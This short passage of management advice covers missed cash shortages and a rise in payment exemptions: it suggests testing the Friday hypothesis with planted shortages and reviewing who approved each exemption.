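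Two missed shortages are too few to show that Fridays are the problem. Before anyone changes the rota, the supervisor could plant the next few shortages alternately on Fridays and other days. The rise in exemptions is easier to interpret because it comes from a complete list of payments, not a sample. A director should ask who approved each exemption and cancel those that nobody can justify, starting with the largest.
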